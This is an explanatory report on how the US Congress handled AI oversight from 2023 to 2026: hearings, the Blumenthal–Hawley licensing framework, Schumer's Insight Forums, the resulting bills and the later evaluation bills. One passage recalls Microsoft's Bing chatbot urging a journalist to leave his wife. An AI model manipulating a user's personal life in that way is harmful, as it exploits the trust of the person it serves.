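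Hartzog wanted Congress to regulate how companies design AI, using the rules that already make manufacturers liable for defective products. He proposed that companies owe duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality to the people whose data they hold. He also wanted outright bans on emotion recognition, predictive policing, social scoring and biometric surveillance in public places. The hearing was friendly, but he disagreed with the framework more than its tone suggested, because he wanted some uses of facial recognition banned, while Blumenthal and Hawley had given it as an example of AI that needs a licence.

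Hawley used much of his time to ask about children. He asked Smith to raise the minimum age for Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was 13, and reminded him that the chatbot had urged a journalist to leave his wife. Smith replied that Microsoft had fixed the fault the next day and that he did not want to stop an eighth grader from getting help with algebra. When Hawley asked why parents should trust the company, Smith said that this was the reason for a licensing obligation. "There isn't a licensing obligation", Hawley answered. The framework would not have settled whether children could use chatbots either, because "strict limits" could mean a ban for everyone under 18 or a filter on what the chatbots discuss with them.

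### Objections to licensing

Jon Ossoff asked again how a law would define the models it covered, as he had asked Altman in May. He asked whether a company would need a licence to train a model, sell it or use it. Smith said mostly to deploy it, and compared this to aviation, where the government certifies a new Boeing before United Airlines can fly it. Developers might also have to tell the oversight body when a training run began and ended. Smith's answer would fill one of the framework's gaps but leave training unlicensed. A thief could still steal a dangerous model before release, and its developer could still use it internally.

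Smith and Dally had less success defining which models should be covered. Dally wanted to judge models by their application, so one that chooses a medical procedure would need oversight but one that adjusts a building's temperature would not. But a general-purpose model can do both. Hirono had made a similar point to Montgomery in May. Smith imagined a university researcher building a small open model that does four things well, including helping to create a virus. A threshold based on size or general capability would miss it. CSET, the Georgetown University centre whose director had discussed licensing at the House Science hearing, said the government would first have to define the safety, responsibility and harm it wanted companies to address.

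Defenders of the framework can reply that it was an outline, which Blumenthal and Hawley had circulated to invite criticism, and that an expert agency could work out and revise the details. This is a good answer for technical details such as which tests to use, but a weaker one for who needs a licence and whether the agency can refuse one, because those decisions determine how much power Congress hands over. As Ossoff said, senators would have to put the scope into words.

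Another objection is that licensing would keep out small firms. Dally worried about academics and entrepreneurs with good ideas, and Smith agreed that a licence should not be so hard to get that only a few big companies could obtain one. In 2023 this mattered little for models like GPT-4, because a company that could spend $100 million on training could also afford to apply for a licence. But any fixed standard will apply to smaller developers as training gets cheaper, and if the government keeps raising the standard to exclude them, it exempts models that it once considered dangerous. The framework's other category could have affected small firms immediately, because a start-up selling facial recognition would need a licence whatever its size.

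The framework did not mention open models, which are a harder case. A developer who publishes a model can test it first and describe its training data, but cannot see most of what people do with it afterwards, so reporting incidents becomes largely guesswork. Smith hoped that data centres could build in safeguards for the open models they ran. Ossoff pointed out that people could load a small model onto a device with no internet connection. Hartzog replied that the government could never follow every copy, and he feared how much surveillance it would need to try. A licence can therefore control an open model only before its release, which makes it more important to say what would count as failing.

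Critics also suspected that the industry would capture its regulator, particularly since OpenAI and Microsoft had both asked for one. The senators had anticipated this and wanted strong conflict-of-interest rules to stop the oversight body's staff from doing favours for a future employer. But a regulator may also depend on companies to explain the technology to it, and such rules would not help with that. The right to sue was probably the better protection, because a victim or a state attorney general could go to court even if the oversight body did nothing.

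### Did the industry shape what senators believed?

Companies can also influence a law by persuading legislators to see a technology as they do. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for this in the subcommittee's six hearings on the oversight of AI in 2023 and 2024. She sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then went through about 15 hours of testimony and grouped passages, most of them about three lines long, by theme. She found three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up:

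- AI will bring enormous benefits.
- Its development is inevitable.
- American companies must lead it, because their success serves the country's interests and values.

Leach's best evidence is about the benefits. In May 2023, Altman said AI might one day help cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not. In July, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without that qualification. On inevitability, Leach quotes Blumenthal saying that a pause in development was not going to happen, and argues that this belief made senators unwilling to consider slowing the technology down.

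That conclusion goes too far. Blumenthal rejected a pause, but six weeks later he proposed a licensing scheme that could have delayed releases. Leach lists Hartzog as a witness but doesn't discuss his testimony, in which he told the senators to resist the idea that AI is inevitable. She also quotes Blumenthal's remark that AI is "a form of expression" as a sign that he might want to protect it as free speech. The hearing record shows that he was asking how Congress could stop deepfakes from interfering in elections without breaching the First Amendment.

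The study has other limits. Leach coded the testimony alone, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have found the same themes. She started from theories about how powerful groups shape what others believe, and looked for dominant beliefs that fit them. Half of the hearings took place in 2024, after the framework came out. She counts 21 witnesses in one place, as does her table, but elsewhere she counts 16 and says that ten of them represented industry.

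The nine witnesses at the three hearings in 2023 were five company executives and four academics. None represented workers, consumers or people harmed by an AI system. This supports Leach's concern about whom the senators heard, but it does not show that the companies got the law they wanted. Two of the executives, Altman and Smith, had asked for licences, and Congress did not create any.

### From licensing to evaluation

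Blumenthal missed his end-of-2023 deadline. John Kennedy had warned at the September hearing that senators were "not nearly ready" to write a well-designed bill and would probably take baby steps. AGORA still listed the framework as a proposal in September 2024, and the two senators did not introduce it as a comprehensive bill before the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

By then the industry's enthusiasm for licensing had faded. In May 2025, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead in the technology. In 2023 he had thought a badly run licensing agency could hurt the United States in its competition with China, but now he treated that competition as a reason not to require approval at all.

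Blumenthal and Hawley returned in September 2025 with a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems for the risk of serious incidents, such as people losing control of a system or a foreign adversary using it as a weapon, and of damage to civil liberties, economic competition and the labour market. Developers that did not take part in the programme could not deploy an advanced system, which makes the bill firmer than the framework in this respect. But the bill sets no score that models must reach, and it replaces the framework's independent oversight body with an existing department.

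The bill had not received a vote a year later. In September 2026, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that AI could threaten human existence, the two senators wrote to congressional leaders to ask for one. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough", they argued in the letter, which Solender (2026) first reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Hawley said the administration was already doing some testing informally and he wanted to make sure it continued.

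He faced opposition from his own party's leaders. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that President Trump called the danger a "hoax" and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the companies could regulate themselves. On 29 September, Trump and Johnson met AI executives, who signed safety commitments that Trump described as "morally binding". Like the voluntary commitments of July 2023, they were not enforceable.

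In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would make large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks and would override state laws on AI development for three years. Senate negotiators went further in a draft that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). This came closer to the power that the September 2023 framework had left unclear. But by the end of the month, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, said that their talks on AI safety had stalled and that no committee would act before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A Republican objection then blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner of Virginia (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing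 AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

Hawley meanwhile returned to lawsuits, the approach he had favoured since May 2023. He announced a bill to make companies liable for recklessly designing AI agents and users liable for recklessly deploying them. He invited Altman to a hearing on 30 September 2026, but Altman declined. OpenAI told Roll Call that it had received the invitation only the previous Friday and that it supported federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". In its statement, OpenAI did not mention licences or say whether the government should be able to stop a release.

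Anthropic's position became clearer in October, when Politico published a draft bill that the company had been showing to a few congressional offices. The draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of doing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that officials would have to prove this in court. In 2023, Amodei had wanted companies to show that a model passed safety tests before they released it. The draft would instead make the government show that the model was dangerous, and even if a model did badly on a test, the government might not be able to convince a judge that it posed an imminent risk.

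Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legal language and did not include everything it wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes Cimino's reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that a company's opening offer to Congress tends to anchor the negotiation, so a weak one does damage even if the company privately wants more. Anthropic said the part of the draft that would override state laws was "not precise enough" and agreed to rewrite it.

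## How did Schumer's forums relate to the hearings, and which bills resulted?

In June 2023, about five weeks after Altman's testimony, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer announced the AI Insight Forums, a series of private meetings with AI experts. He argued that "the typical path" of hearings, in which each senator asks five minutes of questions on a different subject, would not produce good policy before the technology changed again. Congress had long experience of health care and defence but almost none of AI, and he said that even experts weren't sure what legislators should ask. In the speech, which his office published as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, he also promised that the forums "can't and won't replace" the committees' work.

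### Nine closed meetings

Schumer hosted the forums with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. They held nine between 13 September and 6 December. The first had 22 guests, including Altman, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk and civil society leaders. More than 65 senators attended but were not allowed to ask questions, according to Miller's *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (2023). The later meetings were smaller and less formal. They covered innovation, jobs, high-risk uses such as lending and health care, elections, privacy and liability, copyright and transparency, extreme risks, and national security.

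Blumenthal put his July witnesses under oath, and their testimony is public. The forums produced no public transcript, though some guests released written statements or talked to reporters afterwards. At the eighth forum, Schumer asked 17 guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to AI causing a catastrophe such as human extinction. Stuart Russell said afterwards that the guests who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI, but without a transcript, nobody outside the room can check this accusation.

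Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, said that if billionaires wanted to lobby Congress, they should do it in public. "We have a forum for doing that. It's called a hearing", she told reporters, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* (2023). Hawley expected the executives to ask for rules that suited them, and thought Schumer had invited the other guests to improve appearances. Laura MacCleery of UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights group, attended the first forum and told Axios that communities of colour were still unlikely to be present when such decisions were made.

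Bernie Sanders, a frequent critic of big companies, saw nothing wrong with "having a dialogue and listening". Young challenged the critics to name someone who should have been on the list. Mike Capps, who runs the AI company Howso and attended the seventh forum, thought that meeting behind closed doors had helped because no senator was trying to get a clip on television. He found the senators' questions well informed and counted about 80 congressional staff taking notes. *2023’s most pleasant surprise* (Lazzaro, 2023) puts the total number of guests at 165.

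Miller counts 13 union representatives among the 127 guests at the first seven forums, whereas the Judiciary subcommittee heard from none in 2023. The mix of guests varied widely between forums. The national security forum had 21 guests, mostly from technology and defence, with one union and two civil liberties groups represented. At least seven people who testified at the 2023 hearings, including Altman, Bengio and Russell, also attended a forum.

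### What the forums gave the committees

The hearings continued alongside Schumer's forums. The Judiciary subcommittee and the Commerce subcommittee both met the day before the first forum, and the House committees kept holding hearings throughout the autumn. It is less clear whether the forums delayed legislation. After the last two forums, Rounds said that "now it's time for the committees to actually step in", which suggests that some committees had been waiting. But senators introduced several AI bills while the forums were under way, and committees were free to vote on them.

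The hosts published their conclusions on 15 May 2024 as a 31-page roadmap. Its most definite recommendation was on funding. IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap* reports that it called for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation and contained few explicit limits on the technology. The recommendations, listed in Miller, Lennett and Hendrix's *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (2024), include an endorsement of the CREATE AI Act, a bill to set up the National AI Research Resource that witnesses had requested at the hearings. On most other subjects, such as liability, children's safety and a ban on social scoring, the hosts asked committees to "consider" or "explore" legislation. They wanted regulators to be able to impose requirements on high-risk uses case by case where existing law left gaps.

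This approach is closer to Montgomery's precision regulation than to Altman's licences. The hosts did not propose a licensing agency. They asked committees to define artificial general intelligence, estimate how likely it was and then develop a policy on it. Altman had given artificial general intelligence as the main reason for licensing.

Some of the roadmap clearly came from the forums, though in weaker form. At the end of the seventh forum, Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, said that "we must create and enforce protections for creators" so that they could keep control of their identities. Six months later, the roadmap called for committees to consider whether a law was needed against copying a person's voice or likeness. Schumer also scaled back his plans. In December he still talked about comprehensive legislation, but in May he said, "We're not going to wait to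 have one huge comprehensive plan", and left each committee to write its own bills.

### Where the bills came from

The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act has the clearest link to a hearing. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it on 14 June 2023, four weeks after Altman testified. It would have stopped companies from using Section 230 as a defence in civil suits or criminal prosecutions involving generative AI. At the July hearing, Blumenthal told the Senate Judiciary Committee that witnesses at the previous two hearings had said Section 230 should not cover AI, and that he and Hawley had introduced the bill "based on that feedback". The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's announcement, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), also cites the May hearing, but only for the witnesses' agreement that Congress should act. Hawley had been trying to narrow Section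 230 since 2019, so the hearing probably influenced when he introduced the bill more than what it proposed.

Other bills came from members who had attended the hearings but did not credit them. Amy Klobuchar, Hawley and Chris Coons, all members of the Judiciary subcommittee, introduced the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act with two colleagues on 12 September, the day Brad Smith testified. The bill would ban materially deceptive AI audio or video of federal candidates, with exceptions for satire and news reporting, and let candidates sue. In July 2024 Klobuchar told the Senate that witnesses from both parties had agreed on the threat "when we had our hearing", and that guests at a forum had agreed on the need for a federal law (Congressional Record (2024)). She did not say which hearing. If she meant her Rules Committee's hearing on AI and elections on 27 September 2023, it can't have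 inspired the bill, which she had introduced two weeks earlier, though it may have helped her win votes for it.

John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Klobuchar introduced the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act in November 2023. The bill would require large internet platforms to tell users when they used generative AI to create content. Companies using AI for important decisions in high-risk sectors would have to publish reports, and those using it for the most critical purposes, such as running infrastructure, would have to certify that they met testing standards. This resembles what Victoria Espinel had asked for at the Senate Commerce hearing in September, and John Hickenlooper, who chaired that hearing, cosponsored the bill. But when Thune explained the bill on the Senate floor, he credited no hearing and presented it as a lighter alternative to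 President Biden's executive order (Congressional Record, 2023). Companies would certify themselves, which Marcus and Bengio would probably have thought too weak, since they wanted outside reviewers.

Gary Peters wrote bills on the government's own use of AI. In June 2023, three weeks after his hearing on that subject, he introduced the TAG Act, under which agencies would have to tell people when an automated system made an important decision about them and let them appeal to a human. A year later he introduced the PREPARED for AI Act, which would have made agencies assess the risks of an AI system before buying or using it. Jerry Moran, who spoke at the Commerce hearing in September 2023, introduced a bill with Mark Warner that November to make agencies follow the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

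Several bills or ideas predated the hearings at which members discussed them. When Klobuchar questioned Altman on 16 May, she had already introduced the REAL Political Advertisements Act, which would require a disclaimer on political advertisements that use AI-generated images or video. The idea behind the CREATE AI Act was also older, as a federal task force had published a plan for the research resource in January 2023. Amodei asked Congress to fund the resource on 25 July, and Heinrich introduced the bill on 27 July, too soon for the request to have prompted it.

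The dates also rule out a link between the AI Labeling Act and the forums. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, and John Kennedy must have introduced the act, S. 2691, by 27 July, because the Senate numbers its bills in order and LegiScan's *US SB2714* gives that date for the CREATE AI Act, S. 2714. Miller's date of 24 October, the day of the second forum, is therefore too late.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Introduced | Link to a hearing | Furthest stage by January 2025 |
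|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL Political Advertisements Act | Klobuchar | By 16 May 2023 | Older than the Altman hearing | In committee |
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | 14 June 2023 | Blumenthal credited hearing witnesses | In committee; Cruz blocked a vote |
| National AI Commission Act | Lieu, Buck, Eshoo | 20 June 2023 | Two days before the House Science hearing | In committee |
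| AI Labeling Act | Schatz, Kennedy | July 2023 | Kennedy sat on the Judiciary subcommittee | In committee |
| CREATE AI Act | Heinrich, Young, Booker, Rounds | 27 July 2023 | Older idea that witnesses supported | Sent to the full Senate, December 2024 |
| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Klobuchar, Hawley, Coons, Collins, Bennet | 12 September 2023 | Same day as a Judiciary subcommittee hearing | Sent to the full Senate, May 2024; Fischer blocked a vote |
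| Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act | Heinrich, Rounds, Schumer, Young | October 2023 | None; the forum hosts wrote it | In committee; parts entered the defence act |
| Federal AI Risk Management Act | Moran, Warner | November 2023 | Moran spoke at the Commerce hearing | In committee |
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act | Thune, Klobuchar | November 2023 | Chair of the Commerce hearing cosponsored it | Sent to the full Senate, December 2024 |
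| PREPARED for AI Act | Peters, Tillis | 11 June 2024 | Peters had held two hearings on AI | Sent to the full Senate, December 2024 |

The National AI Commission Act, a House bill, would have put off most decisions. According to the American Action Forum's *AI Legislation Tracker*, its commission would have reported six months after its members were appointed, again six months later, and again a year after that.

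### Why the bills stalled

The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, the bill with the best claim to have come from a hearing, ran into a problem of committee jurisdiction. The Judiciary subcommittee had taken the testimony, but the Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee, where Ted Cruz was the ranking member. The committee did nothing with it. On 13 December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill immediately unless a senator objects. Cruz objected, complaining that the Commerce Committee had never debated the bill or heard testimony on it, according to the Congressional Record (2023).

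Cruz also objected to the bill itself, saying that exposing every AI company to lawsuits would hurt American firms in their competition with China. Hawley reminded him that he had once recommended letting people take technology companies to court instead of regulating them. Cruz replied that he still liked the threat of lawsuits, but only when Congress aimed it at particular misconduct. Hawley wanted people to be able to sue AI companies just as they can sue the maker of a contaminated baby powder. On the left, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, whose president had testified in March, signed a letter against the bill. TechFreedom's *Eliminating Section 230 for AI Puts All User Generated Content at Risk* describes the letter as a warning about free expression and content moderation.

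Senator Amy Klobuchar's Rules Committee approved the deepfake ban and a separate bill requiring disclaimers on political advertisements substantially generated by AI, each by 9 votes to 2, according to her office's *Senate Committee Passes Three Bills to Safeguard Elections from AI*. On 31 July 2024, less than 100 days before the election, she asked for unanimous consent to pass both. Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the committee's ranking Republican, objected to each bill, blocking the requests. She said that the ban was too broad, covered common image-editing programs and would discourage legitimate political speech. Klobuchar answered that lawyers from both parties had drafted it and that Hawley was its lead Republican. She added that 18 states, some run by Republicans, had already passed laws on the subject.

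If one senator objects, the Senate can still pass a bill, but it must spend days debating it and usually needs 60 votes to end the debate. Schumer, who controlled the Senate's schedule, praised both of Klobuchar's bills that afternoon but did not set aside time for them before or after the election.

The Commerce Committee approved ten AI bills on the same day, including the CREATE AI Act and Thune's bill. The August recess was about to start in an election year, and according to Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024), there was too little time left to pass them, except perhaps as part of a bill that Congress had to pass anyway. The House Science Committee approved nine more in September, including its own version of the CREATE AI Act (Axios, 2024). The Commerce Committee did not formally send its version to the full Senate until 17 December (FastDemocracy's *CREATE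 AI Act of 2024*), less than three weeks before the Congress ended.

A broader disagreement about how strictly to regulate AI lay behind these delays. Thune wanted the same light regulation that he believed had made the American internet industry successful, and Cruz accused many Democrats of wanting "a very heavy hand". This disagreement mattered a great deal for bills that would create new duties for companies or let people sue them, and less for bills that gave out money or computing power.

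### What became law

None of the ten bills in the table became law under its own name, but Congress put parts of one, the Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act, into the annual defence act that Biden signed in December 2023. The four forum hosts had introduced the bill that October, around the time they announced the second forum, so at most one forum could have influenced it. The parts that became law were a bug bounty programme, under which the government pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems, and a study of the weaknesses of military AI. The defence act also included a prize competition for technology that detects and watermarks AI-generated media. These provisions concern the Defense Department and place no requirements on companies that sell chatbots to the public.

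One of the ten bills that the Commerce Committee approved in July 2024 led to a law on harmful uses of AI. The Take It Down Act, which Cruz and Klobuchar first proposed in June 2024, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate passed it in December 2024, but the House did not act in time. The sponsors reintroduced it, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. The law covers a narrower subject than any the witnesses had argued over in 2023.

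On 30 October 2023, between the second and third forums, Biden acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14110. The order used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs and safety test results to the government. It also directed federal agencies to write standards and guidance on AI. Thune warned a month later that a new administration could easily reverse such an order, leaving companies uncertain about the rules. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting requirement because no statute contained it.

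### The bills that came back

Klobuchar reintroduced her deepfake ban in the Senate on 31 March 2025. It went back to the Rules Committee, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* still listed it there in June 2026. ModernAction's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* listed the House version as in committee in May 2026, with no vote scheduled. Republicans had by then taken control of the Senate, so Klobuchar no longer chaired the Rules Committee, which had approved her bill in 2024.

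The CREATE AI Act has advanced further. Obernolte and the Virginia Democrat Don Beyer introduced it in the House in March 2025, and the Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026 (LegiScan's *US HB2385*). The bill would mainly cost public money and would not require any company to test a model or get permission to release one, which helps explain why nobody on the committee voted against it. Zoe Lofgren, still the committee's ranking member, said she hoped the House would take up this and the committee's other AI bills before the Congress ends in January 2027, according to the Office of Representative Lofgren. In September 2026, LegiScan listed no action on the bill since the vote.
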